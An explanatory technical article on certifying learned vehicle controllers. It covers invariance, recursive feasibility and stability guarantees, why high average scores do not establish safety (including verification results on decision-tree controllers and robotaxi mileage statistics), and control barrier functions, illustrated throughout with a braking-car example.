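# Certifying learned controllers by invariance, feasibility and stability guarantees

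## What a learned controller is and what a guarantee about it says

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a machine into commands for it. Cruise control, for example, reads a car's speed and sets the throttle. Engineers have traditionally derived such rules by hand from the physics of the machine. A learned controller instead gets its parameters, the adjustable numbers in the rule, from data or from trial and error. Today it is usually a neural network with a few thousand to several billion parameters. Learned controllers fly racing drones, guide four-legged robots over rough ground and drive cars.

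Nobody can tell from those numbers what the network will do in every situation. Whoever certifies the controller therefore has to prove a statement about its behaviour that covers a whole range of situations. Control theory offers three main kinds of statement: that the vehicle stays inside a safe set (invariance), that the controller never runs out of admissible plans (recursive feasibility), and that the vehicle returns to a target state (stability). These are easy to confuse, and a controller can satisfy any one of them and still behave in a way that a passenger would call a failure.

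### State, input, disturbance and closed loop

The state of a vehicle is the list of numbers from which one can predict its motion, given what happens to it next: position, heading and speed, for instance. The input is whatever the controller can command, such as a steering angle or a braking force. The disturbance collects everything else that moves the vehicle, including gusts, slopes and the errors of the model itself. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write one time step as

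$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(x_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ the input, $w_k$ the disturbance, $f$ the vehicle model and $\pi$ the controller, also known as the policy. Putting the second equation into the first gives the closed loop, in which the outcome of each step feeds the next decision. (In open loop, by contrast, the vehicle runs through a fixed list of inputs whatever happens.) Every guarantee discussed here is about the closed loop. The same network that stops a light car in time may run a loaded van into the obstacle.

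*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) explains that reinforcement learning researchers usually write $f$ so that the next state is a random draw, while control engineers write it as a deterministic function and add a disturbance. The difference matters for certification because a guarantee against every disturbance up to a fixed size holds on every run, while a probabilistic guarantee allows some runs to fail.

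### Four ways of learning a controller

In reinforcement learning, the controller tries inputs in a simulator or on the vehicle, and an algorithm adjusts the controller's parameters to raise the return, the sum of rewards over a run. The common "model-free" versions require almost no knowledge of the vehicle but a great deal of data. Schoellig and colleagues list their guarantees as "none intrinsic" in an overview of methods.

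Imitation learning fits a network to pairs of state and input recorded from an expert, often a human driver. How well the network performs in other states depends on what the recordings cover, and a good driver seldom visits the states that matter most for certification.

A third approach keeps an optimiser in the loop and learns only the model $f$. At every step, model predictive control (MPC) finds the sequence of inputs over the next $N$ steps that minimises an objective while keeping the predicted states within the constraints. It applies the first input, then repeats the optimisation from the new state. Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate this on a simulated vehicle that crosses bumpy terrain under a speed limit. The controller learns the shape of the terrain with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that returns an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. When the optimiser used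 the estimate without a margin, the vehicle broke the speed limit. A margin of two standard deviations reduced the violations but made the objective worse.

When MPC is too slow for the onboard computer, engineers can solve the optimisation problem offline for many states and train a network to reproduce the solutions. This is called approximate MPC. The network is often much faster than the optimiser and takes the same time at every step. But its outputs differ slightly from the optimiser's, so guarantees proved for the optimiser hold for the network only if some margin or correction compensates for the error.

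### A car that can no longer stop

The running example is a braking task. A car drives at speed $v$ towards a stopped obstacle at distance $d$. The state is the pair $(d, v)$, the only input is the braking, and the brakes deliver at most 8 m/s². *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) studies nearly the same task with a limit of 10 m/s². The reward there is minus the square of the braking, so a controller that never brakes would get the highest possible return, zero, and only a separate constraint, $d \ge 0$, rules it out.

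A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop. At 20 m/s and 8 m/s² that is 25 m, and the stop takes 2.5 seconds. If the car is doing 20 m/s and is 20 m from an obstacle, it has not hit anything yet, but even under full braking it will reach the obstacle after about 1.4 seconds, still moving at 9 m/s. To stop within 20 m, it would have had to be travelling at 17.9 m/s or less. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) uses this relation to protect a learned driver. It converts the free distance into the highest speed from which the car can still stop and caps the driver's command at that speed.

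The example separates two sets that informal talk of "safe states" runs together. The constraint set $X$ contains the states that the specification allows, here all those with $d \ge 0$. The recoverable set $R$ contains the allowed states from which some available sequence of inputs keeps the vehicle in allowed states for ever:

$$R = \{\, x_0 \in X : \text{there are inputs } u_0, u_1, \dots \text{ with } x_k \in X \text{ for all } k \,\}.$$

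For the braking car without disturbances, $R$ consists of the states with $d \ge v^2/16$. The car at 20 m and 20 m/s is in $X$ but outside $R$. Massiani, Heim and colleagues define the same set in general form in *Safe Value Functions* (2021), using its older name, the viability kernel, and note that a run that leaves it fails within finite time. Other authors call it the maximal control-invariant set or the maximum endlessly feasible region. *Optimal Driving Under Traffic Signal Uncertainty* (2022), which studies cars approaching a red light, calls the set's boundary the "parabola of last resort". The car may not cross this parabola while the light is red, even if the light is due to turn green in time, because the signal might fail to change.

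The recoverable set $R$ is a property of the vehicle and its brakes, and a particular controller may still crash from a state inside it. Yang and colleagues trained a small network on their braking task and tested it from many starting states during training. After 10 iterations, fast cars that could still have stopped ran into the obstacle. After 10,000 iterations, the states from which the network stayed safe nearly filled the recoverable set. MPC also crashed in some runs that began in recoverable states when its constraint covered only the next few steps of 0.1 seconds. With a constraint over ten steps, this defect almost disappeared. Membership of $R$ shows only that some controller could save the car, so a certifier still has to establish whether this one will.

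### Invariance, recursive feasibility and stability

A set $S$ is invariant if the closed loop never leaves it once inside. It is enough to check a single step:

$$x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x, \pi(x), w) \in S \quad \text{for every disturbance } w \in W,$$

where $W$ holds all disturbances within the assumed bound. If one step cannot leave $S$, neither can two, nor any number. Safety follows when $S$ also lies inside the constraint set. Proofs commonly rest on a barrier function, which marks the edge of $S$ and whose value the closed loop cannot push past a threshold.

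The literature also uses a weaker notion, control invariance, which requires only that some input keeps the state in $S$. This is a property of the vehicle, so a certificate for a learned controller needs the stronger version, which uses the network's own input. A set of recoverable states is not enough either, because it need not be invariant. For example, the braking car can recover from every state with $d \ge 30$ m and $v \le 20$ m/s, since it can stop within 25 m. But a car at 30 m and 20 m/s immediately leaves this set, whatever it does. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, note that the same problem affects sets that engineers compute numerically, often with neural networks. An approximation from the inside need not be invariant, and if it is not, the guarantee built on it is lost. When a method divides the states into a finite grid, the computed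 recoverable set may even include unsafe states, according to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025).

Recursive feasibility concerns controllers that solve an optimisation problem while driving. Let $F$ be the set of states in which the problem has a solution, and $u^*(x)$ the first input of the solution that the optimiser returns in state $x$. The guarantee is

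$$x \in F \;\Rightarrow\; f(x, u^*(x), w) \in F \quad \text{for every } w \in W.$$

If the problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. This is invariance again, applied to $F$. Without this guarantee, the optimiser may at some step find no solution, leaving the vehicle without a valid command. Suppose the braking car plans only half a second ahead. Full braking from 20 m/s covers 9 m in that time, so at constant speed the planner keeps finding collision-free plans until the gap has shrunk to 9 m, although braking should have begun at 25 m. The usual remedy is to require every plan to end in a set where the vehicle can remain safely. A network alone solves no optimisation problem, so for reinforcement learning or imitation the guarantee matters only when an optimiser processes the network's output, for example in a safety filter that checks each proposed input against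 a backup plan.

Stability is about a target state $\bar{x}$, such as the centre of the lane with the car pointing straight ahead. The target must be an equilibrium, a state in which the closed loop remains if nothing disturbs it. It is stable if a vehicle that starts nearby stays nearby, and asymptotically stable if the vehicle also converges to it. In the form that Schoellig and colleagues use, asymptotic stability means that

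$$\|x_k - \bar{x}\| \le \beta(\|x_0 - \bar{x}\|, k) \quad \text{for all } k \ge 0,$$

where $\beta$ grows with the initial distance and shrinks to zero as $k$ increases. The starting states from which the vehicle returns make up the region of attraction. With a persistent disturbance the vehicle generally reaches only a neighbourhood of the target, and a second term, which grows with the disturbance, joins the right-hand side. The standard proof exhibits a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that falls at every step.

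| Guarantee | Applies to | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Any closed loop | Leaving the set $S$, and so any violation if $S$ lies inside the constraint set | A car that never arrives |
| Recursive feasibility | Closed loops with an optimiser | A step at which the optimiser finds no plan | An endless supply of feasible plans for the wrong constraint |
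| Stability | Closed loops with a target state | Drifting away from the target or circling it for ever, for starts in the region of attraction | A car that leaves its lane on the way back to the centre |

The last column deserves some detail, because each entry describes a controller that a developer could truthfully present as proven.

A car parked with its engine off satisfies every distance constraint forever, but it goes nowhere. Lunardi and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem in robot arms. The arm's rest states form an invariant set that engineers know without computing it, but a controller that must always be able to come to rest by the end of its short plan moves the arm slowly.

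A planner can find a feasible plan for the wrong constraint when its optimisation problem differs from the task. If an obstacle is missing from the planner's map, the planner will find an admissible plan at every step up to the collision, and the proof of recursive feasibility will still be correct. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraints the designer writes into the optimiser from those the real task imposes, and require the designer's constraints to be at least as strict at the current step.

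For the stable car, the bound $\beta$ may allow the error to grow before it shrinks. If $\beta(r, k) = 3r \cdot 0.9^k$ and the error is only the sideways distance from the centre of the lane, a car that starts 0.5 m off centre may be up to 1.35 m off one step later. A car 1.8 m wide in a lane 3.5 m wide has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so this bound does not rule out leaving the lane.

Computer scientists, following Leslie Lamport, distinguish safety from liveness. A safety property ("something bad never happens") can fail within a finite part of a run, and no later behaviour repairs the failure. A liveness property ("something good eventually happens") cannot fail in finite time, because the good thing may still happen. *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (2026) and Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, identify invariance with safety and convergence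 with liveness. One recorded crash from inside $S$, with all assumptions met, therefore refutes a claim of invariance, but no recording of any length refutes the bare claim that the car converges to the centre of its lane. The certifier can make the convergence claim refutable by requiring an explicit function $\beta$, which sets a numerical limit at every step, so that a log can show that the car exceeded it.

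Most real specifications need more than one guarantee. The braking car should stop, avoid the obstacle on the way, and remain stopped, a combination known as reach-avoid-stay. The mathematical conditions for stability and safety can conflict, so *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints* (2020) treats them jointly. Its theorems show that suitable functions exist but not how to construct them.

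### What a complete claim has to name

Safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal statement of the problem, as Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, observe. It follows that a claim without its assumptions cannot be checked, and often has no content at all. A complete claim names six things. For the braking car they might read:

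- starting states: every $(d, v)$ with $v$ at most 20 m/s and $d \ge 0.2v + v^2/12.8$, which is about 35 m at full speed;
- constraint set: $d \ge 0$;
- time horizon: unlimited;
- vehicle model: motion in a straight line, with brakes that command 8 m/s² and respond after at most 0.2 seconds;
- disturbance bound: actual braking falls short of the command by at most 1.6 m/s²;
- operating conditions: dry, level asphalt, and an obstacle that does not move and that the sensors have located correctly.

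The claim is either false or trivial unless it specifies the starting states. A car five metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s is a counterexample if the claim covers every state. If the claim only has to hold for some states, any controller that leaves a parked car parked satisfies it.

The constraint set is just as easy to leave out. Without it, a developer can correctly report that the closed loop has an invariant set, but this is true of every closed loop, because the set of all states, including collisions, is invariant under any controller.

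A short time horizon can make a car look safe when a collision is already unavoidable. If a car is 20 m from an obstacle and approaching it at 20 m/s, one second of full braking leaves it 4 m away and still moving. The guarantee "no collision within the next second" is therefore provably true of that car.

The vehicle model matters even for a task this simple. Yang and colleagues advance their car in steps of 0.1 seconds and hold the speed constant within each step. With braking at 8 m/s², this gives a stopping distance of 26 m from 20 m/s, instead of the 25 m for continuous motion. That overestimate is cautious, but omitting the brake delay underestimates the distance. A delay of 0.2 seconds at 20 m/s adds 4 m, which in many otherwise careful calculations is more than the margin between stopping in time and hitting the obstacle.

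A claim about a controller is useful only if it states a bound on disturbances. If disturbances can be arbitrarily large, a strong enough push will carry the car out of any set worth certifying. If they are assumed to be zero, the proof doesn't cover real driving. The braking shortfall of 1.6 m/s² in the list above already lengthens the braking distance from 25 m to 31 m, before accounting for any delay.

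The bound's credibility depends on the operating conditions. On a wet road that halves the available braking, the car needs 50 m. If the obstacle moves, the bound must also include the distance it covers while the car is braking, as in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) for robots that meet moving obstacles head-on. A cyclist approaching at 5 m/s covers 12.5 m in the 2.5 seconds of braking, which raises the required distance from 25 m to 37.5 m. Operating conditions are probably the hardest of the six entries to state accurately. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop on verification, lists modelling an unpredictable physical environment among the field's open problems. In one of its case studies, engineers had formalised 20 requirements for a robot arm for catching space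 debris. Trials on a physical testbed showed that the hardware fell short of requirements that had appeared satisfied in simulation.

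## Why a high average score does not show that a controller is safe

Developers of learned controllers seldom publish a claim with all six entries. They usually publish an average score, which they compute by running the controller from many starting states, adding up the reward in each run and taking the mean. Vernade and colleagues trace the difference to the history of two fields. Control engineers worked on physical plants and came to expect a certificate of stability or safety with each new method, while reinforcement learning researchers worked mostly in simulators, where a crash does no damage, and looked for a good result on a standard benchmark.

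### A mean and a claim about every run

Let $G$ be the return of one run of $T$ steps. Training maximises the expected return, and testing estimates it from $N$ sampled runs:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim p_0}[G] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i .$$

Here $p_0$ is the distribution from which the tester draws starting states, and the expectation also covers any randomness in the disturbances. The safety claim for a set of starting states $X_0$ is

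$$x_k \in X \quad \text{for every } x_0 \in X_0,\ \text{every disturbance sequence in } W \text{ and every } k \ge 0 .$$

The mean score weights each starting state by its probability under $p_0$, so rare starts get almost no weight. The safety claim covers every starting state, so a single bad start refutes it. The mean also excludes anything that happens after step $T$, and good runs can offset bad ones.

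In CartPole, a standard test problem, a controller balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right along a rail at every step. It earns one point per step until the pole tips by more than 12 degrees or the cart strays too far from the centre. A run lasts at most 500 steps, so a perfect score is 500.

Two controllers can both average 490 out of 500 but differ in how often they fail early. One might drop the pole at step 490 in every run, while the other completes 98% of its runs perfectly and fails immediately in the remaining 2%. Over the first 200 steps, the first controller never fails and the second fails in one run out of fifty. Rarer failures barely change the mean. If a fraction $p$ of runs fails and the rest are perfect, the mean falls by at most $500p$, which is 0.05 points for one failure in 10,000 runs.

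### Six controllers with near-perfect scores

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, measured how much a controller's average score can differ from its safety. Their controllers are decision trees, in which a chain of yes-or-no questions about the state, such as whether the pole's angle exceeds some threshold, leads to a fixed action. They trained 21 CartPole controllers to imitate a neural network and another 32 directly by reinforcement learning. From each group they picked three that had averaged at least 490 over 30 runs. CartPole should be a favourable case for the average score because its reward counts exactly the steps before a violation, so a high score cannot come from a reward that ignores safety.

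Their verifier starts with a box containing every permitted starting state. The decision tree's thresholds divide the box into pieces, each with a single action. The verifier uses the cart's equations of motion to advance each piece one step, encloses the result in a new box, and repeats. If every box stays inside the constraint set for $n$ steps, no starting state in the original box can lead to a failure within those $n$ steps.

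The verifier proved all six controllers safe for the first 10 steps, which is as far as earlier work on tree controllers for this task had checked. It could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and for one of them the proof ended after 27. Ranking the controllers by average return did not give the same order as ranking them by how many steps the verifier could prove safe.

A proof can end at step 27 even if the pole does not fall at step 28, because the boxes are slightly larger than the sets they enclose. When a box just overlaps a threshold, the software splits off the small overlapping part and gives it an action that perhaps no real run would take, and such errors build up. In a separate check, König and colleagues divided the critical part of the start box into 16 smaller boxes, and in 16 of 21 cases the proof then got past the step at which it had first failed. They therefore also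 looked for actual failures by simulation and found some before step 200 for two of the six controllers. For the other four, they report neither a proof nor a failure. Of all 21 imitation trees, 20 failed from at least one of $10^8$ sampled starts.

One of the two controllers with confirmed failures, a tree ten questions deep, failed from only 12 of those $10^8$ starts. Its failure probability is therefore about $p = 1.2 \times 10^{-7}$, and the chance that 1,000 test runs reveal it is

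$$1 - (1-p)^{1000} \approx 0.00012,$$

or about 0.01%. The number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure is

$$N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx 25 \text{ million}.$$

Twelve failures give only a rough estimate of $p$, so the true number of runs could be between about 14 and 48 million. At CartPole's usual 50 steps per second, 25 million runs of 200 steps would take more than three years on a physical cart. Even if every failing run scored zero, the failures would lower the mean return by only 0.00006 points.

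### Repairing the controllers, and the effect on return

VESPA also uses the failed proofs to retrain the controller. When a box leaves the constraint set, the software traces it back along the actions that led there (10 steps for CartPole), because by the time of the violation it is too late to recover. Half of the new training runs start from these earlier regions and half from ordinary starts. The verifier checks the new tree, and the loop repeats up to 11 times. For comparison, König and colleagues ran the same loop with ordinary starts only.

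In the second task, MountainCar, a car in a valley must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb the hill on the right. "Safe" has an unusual meaning here: the car reaches the top within 200 steps, which is a liveness property with a deadline.

| | CartPole (48 runs) | MountainCar (60 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 63.8 steps proved on average | 55.7% of starts proved on average |
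| After repair with traced-back starts | At least 92.7 steps on average, no full proof | Full proof in 53 runs |
| After repair with ordinary starts | At least 85.2 steps on average, no full proof | Full proof in 46 runs |
| Mean return before repair | 496 | 84 |
| Mean return with traced-back starts | 423 | 92 |
| Mean return with ordinary starts | 477 | 92 |

The traced-back starts mainly saved time on CartPole, where two rounds with them achieved as much as ten without them. Of these 48 runs, 40 ended because the verifier ran out of memory, so the step counts are lower bounds and the quality of the final controllers is unknown.

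On CartPole, the proofs grew longer but the average return fell by 73 points. König and colleagues suggest that the return fell because retraining runs stopped at step 200 while the return covers 500 steps, so nothing in the retraining rewarded balance after step 200. The median return was still 492, so a minority of badly damaged controllers accounts for most of the loss. In MountainCar, the reward, much like the property, favours reaching the top quickly, and the return rose. The CartPole loss therefore looks like an effect of the training set-up rather than an unavoidable result of obtaining a proof.

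The proofs hold for a known, deterministic model with two or four state variables and a small tree. Other researchers have built similar repair loops for neural networks, whose decision boundaries are harder for a verifier to handle.

### What a series of clean runs establishes

Most developers have no verifier for their controller, only a series of test runs without a failure. Such a series does support a definite statement. Suppose each run fails independently with the same unknown probability $p$. Then the chance that $N$ runs are all clean is $(1-p)^N$. A value of $p$ that makes this chance smaller than 5% is hard to reconcile with a clean series. The largest value that survives solves $(1-p)^N = 0.05$, which gives

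$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

If a controller completes $N$ test runs without failing, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about $3/N$. Here, 95% confidence means that a tester who always uses this method will state a bound that is too low in at most 5% of cases.

If a controller completes 1,000 test runs without a collision, the upper bound on its collision rate is 0.3%. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 cars that each make ten emergency stops a day could have up to 300 collisions a day. A million collision-free runs would lower this limit to 0.3 a day, if the tests start from conditions like those the fleet meets. If the fleet meets dangerous starting conditions a hundred times as often as the tests included them, collisions could be up to a hundred times as frequent.

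No value of $N$ brings the bound to zero. Even a failure rate of exactly zero would not prove the controller safe, because a single bad starting state among a continuum of good ones has probability zero. Testers can often learn more from the same runs by recording how close each one came to a violation, not just whether one occurred, but the result still describes only a distribution.

### Deaths per mile

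Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, which the research organisation RAND published in 2016, applied the zero-failure bound to road deaths by treating each mile as one run. In 2013, American drivers caused or suffered crashes that killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

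without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years, and RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) noted that no known fleet was that large. Google's had 55 cars, which had covered about 1.3 million miles.

The figure of 275 million miles applies only if no deaths occur. If some do, estimating their rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths. At the human fatality rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

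Driverless fleets have since reached the first of these distances, 275 million miles. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, up from just over 220 million three months earlier (Waymo, 2026). At that pace, about 50 million miles a quarter, it would have passed 275 million in July. If nobody had died in the 271.3 million miles, the bound would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate in 2013. A single death would raise the bound to 1.75.

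Waymo does not make this calculation. It reports no separate figure for deaths because it considers its mileage still too low for a statistically significant comparison in the areas where it drives. The calculation also depends on which deaths count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports a case from Dallas in which, according to police, a car struck a man and caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Anyone who wants to use the bound has to define failure before looking at the record, because the definition determines whether such a death counts against the Waymo.

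The bound also assumes one controller under fixed conditions, whereas Waymo's total combines miles from many software releases. If a new release might behave differently, its miles must be counted from zero. Driving 275 million miles would then take more than 16 months at Waymo's mid-2026 pace, and the next release may well be on the road long before then.

The result is also hard to compare with human drivers. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars travel only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance, while the figure of 1.09 covers all American roads and includes motorcycles. Waymo itself advises against comparing its cars with a national average. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the miles are driven without a passenger, so there are fewer people in the car who could be killed.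 When the same objection is raised about injuries, Waymo replies that its figures include people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on who is on board, have fallen by about as much.

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to measure outcomes less rare than death. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than its benchmark for human drivers on the same kinds of city streets, or about 3 crashes compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury. These averages are strong evidence that the cars reduce injuries on those streets.

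A controller can have a good average record and still have a serious weakness in one situation. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones had led California regulators to intervene. The published crash comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, because Waymo had driven too few freeway miles to include them, so freeway construction zones had no weight in the average.

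### Penalties and limits on expected cost

A high average score does not show that a controller is safe, even if the developer subtracts a large penalty from the reward whenever the controller violates a constraint. A high score then requires few violations, but it is still a mean, so a small gain in every run can outweigh the penalty for a rare crash.

In the braking-car example, the penalty for a crash must be very large for the safer controller to have the higher mean return. The reward at each 0.1-second step is minus the square of the braking, so a stop from 20 m/s at constant braking $a$ takes $200/a$ steps and has a return of $-200a$. Suppose one controller always brakes at 5 m/s² and always stops in time, for a return of $-1{,}000$. A second controller brakes at 4.9 m/s², for a return of $-980$, except in one run out of 10,000, when it does not brake at all and hits the obstacle.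 The second controller has the higher mean unless the crash penalty exceeds about 200,000, which is 200 times the size of the return from an ordinary stop. If it crashes only once in a million runs, the penalty must exceed about 20 million.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues showed that, under suitable conditions, any penalty for violations above some finite size makes the optimal controller safe. But their theorem applies to the controller that maximises the penalised return, and training generally finds only an approximation to it. A penalty also influences training only if a violation occurs during training. König and colleagues subtracted 100 points at the first violation when they retrained their CartPole controllers. Each round of retraining had 100,000 steps, enough for 500 runs of 200 steps. If a controller fails from 12 in $10^8$ ordinary starts, the chance that any of 500 such runs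 incurs the penalty is 0.006%, so the size of the penalty hardly matters.

Another approach keeps the reward as it is and adds a separate limit on expected cost. If $c(x)$ is 1 when the state $x$ lies outside the constraint set and 0 otherwise, the training problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k} r(x_k,u_k)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k} c(x_k)\Big] \le d .$$

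Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. Its advantage is that extra reward cannot justify more violations than the limit $d$ allows. But $d$ limits only the average number of steps per run that the vehicle spends in violation. With $d = 0.01$, one run in a hundred may contain a single step in violation, or one run in 10,000 may contain a hundred.

The limit $d$ on expected cost also bounds the probability of failure. A run with any violation has a cost of at least 1, so the probability that a run contains a violation is at most $d$. This is a modest guarantee for $d = 0.01$, but no guarantee for $d = 1$, because the controller may then leave the constraint set once in every run. Only $d = 0$ ensures that the probability of a violation is zero, and no finite number of runs without violations can establish that the expected cost is zero. König and colleagues distinguish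 cumulative constraints, which apply to a run as a whole, from state-wise constraints, which apply at each step. Invariance is a state-wise constraint.

### An average that equals a probability of safety

It would be wrong to conclude that averages can never express safety. Omidi, Petrik and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs*, construct one that does. They consider a vehicle with finitely many states and random disturbances of known distribution, and they make two changes to the usual set-up. The reward is 1 at each step inside the constraint set and 0 outside it. And any state outside the constraint set becomes absorbing, so that in the model a vehicle that has left the set once can never return. The quantity of interest is the long-run average from a given start,

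$$g^\pi(x_0) = \lim_{N \to \infty} \frac{1}{N}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \mathbf{1}\{x_k \in X\}\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{x_k \in X\}$ is the reward just described.

A run that never leaves the constraint set scores 1 at every step, so its long-run average is 1. A run that leaves at any time scores only finitely many points before the zeros begin, so its long-run average is 0. The expected value of a quantity that is either 1 or 0 is the probability that it is 1, so $g^\pi(x_0)$ equals the probability that the vehicle stays in the constraint set forever. Omidi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the best controller, which is that some controller can keep the vehicle safe from $x_0$ with probability at least $\alpha$ exactly when the largest achievable average from $x_0$ is at least $\alpha$.

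Without the absorbing states, a car that left its lane in every run but spent only 1% of its time outside it would average 0.99 instead of 0. The average is also computed separately for each starting state, so safe starts cannot make up for unsafe ones. A controller that scores 1 from every permitted start satisfies the safety claim in this model for every disturbance that has a positive probability.

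The criterion has no time limit, so a controller with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure at each step, in every state, is certain to fail eventually and scores 0. For most vehicles, a certifier would probably prefer a finite horizon, such as their service life.

Omidi and colleagues compute the best average by solving a linear program. They tested this in simulation on an inverted pendulum and on a point mass that moves along a line. For the pendulum, the set of starting states with at least a 40% chance of permanent safety was nearly twice as large as the set with certain safety. For the point mass, the two sets differed little. Requiring certainty therefore excludes many starting states for the pendulum but few for the point mass.

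Both systems have continuous states, which the method rounds to a grid of 161 by 161 or 201 by 201 points. It estimates the transition probabilities from 100 random draws for each pair of state and action. An outcome with a probability of 0.1% has a 90% chance of never appearing in 100 draws, in which case the method assigns it a probability of zero. The theorem is exact for the finite model, but that model can omit rare events that occur in the physical system, for the same reason that a test of 1,000 runs can miss them.

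Averages are also the right measure of how useful a controller is. A car that stays parked can be safe, and only its return, or the number of passengers it delivers, shows that it is useless. When two controllers have the same certificate, the one with the higher mean return is usually the better choice. A city that wants to know whether robotaxis reduce injuries also needs an average, because it cares about the total over all trips. Waymo presents its crash statistics as a check after deployment. It decides whether a release is safe enough for the road with a separate safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that no unreasonable risk remains.

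## Proving that the vehicle stays in a safe set

A barrier function reduces proving that a set is invariant to checking an inequality about a single instant. If the inequality holds at every state in the set, no run that starts there can leave.

### The margin and its rate of change

A barrier function $h$ gives each state a number that is zero or positive inside the set $S$ and negative outside, so that $S = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}$. It measures the margin that the vehicle has left. As the vehicle moves, the margin changes at a rate $\dot h$, and the condition on this rate is

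$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h, \qquad \gamma > 0 .$$

The margin may shrink, but the smaller it is, the more slowly it must shrink, and at $h = 0$ it may not shrink at all. To see why this keeps the vehicle inside, multiply $h$ by $e^{\gamma t}$. The product changes at the rate $e^{\gamma t}(\dot h + \gamma h)$, which the condition makes zero or positive. The product therefore never falls below its starting value, and

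$$h(x(t)) \ge h(x(0))\, e^{-\gamma t}.$$

If the vehicle starts in $S$, the right-hand side is never negative, so the vehicle stays in $S$.

For the braking car, let $a$ be the greatest braking and $b$ the braking that the controller applies. The margin is the distance that would remain after a full stop,

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The distance changes at the rate $-v$ and the speed at the rate $-b$, so

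$$\dot h = -v + \frac{v b}{a}.$$

Putting this into the condition and solving for $b$ gives the least braking that the condition allows:

$$b \ge a\left(1 - \frac{\gamma h}{v}\right).$$

At $d = 40$ m and $v = 20$ m/s, with $a = 8$ m/s² and $\gamma = 1$ per second, the margin is $h = 40 - 25 = 15$ m and the minimum required braking is $8 \times (1 - 15/20) = 2$ m/s². At $h = 0$, the minimum is 8 m/s², which is full braking. The required braking never exceeds $a$ while $h \ge 0$, so the brakes can always supply it.

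The constant $\gamma$ sets how early the car must start braking. At 20 m/s, some braking is first required at 65 m if $\gamma = 0.5$, at 45 m if $\gamma = 1$ and at 30 m if $\gamma = 4$. According to the history in *Control Barrier Functions*, Nagumo showed in the 1940s that it is enough to require $\dot h \ge 0$ on the boundary of $S$, which would let the car drive at full speed until the last possible moment. Later authors required $\dot h \ge 0$ throughout $S$, which would force the car to brake fully even with the obstacle a kilometre away. The modern condition lies between these extremes. For closed and bounded sets with a smooth boundary, it is also necessary in the sense that any controller that keeps the vehicle in $S$ satisfies some version of it, with an increasing function of $h$ in place of $\gamma h$.

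*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) uses the same construction to keep a car in its lane. The margin is the space left at the side minus the distance the car needs to stop drifting. A car 6 feet wide in a 12-foot lane has about 0.9 m on each side. If it drifts at 1 m/s and may accelerate sideways at no more than 2 m/s², it needs 0.25 m to stop drifting, so it must be correcting at the full 2 m/s² by the time it is 0.65 m off centre.

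Outside $S$, where $h$ is negative, the condition requires the margin to grow, so if a disturbance pushes a vehicle out of the set, the vehicle returns to it. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) uses this to show that, under disturbances, a somewhat larger set than $S$ stays invariant. The braking car cannot recover this way, because at $h < 0$ the formula requires more than full braking, so $h$ has to account for the disturbance from the start. If the brakes can fall short of the command by up to 1.6 m/s², the margin becomes $d - v^2/12.8$, and the smallest braking command allowed at 40 m and 20 m/s rises from 2 to 5.2 m/s².

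### Filtering the output of any controller

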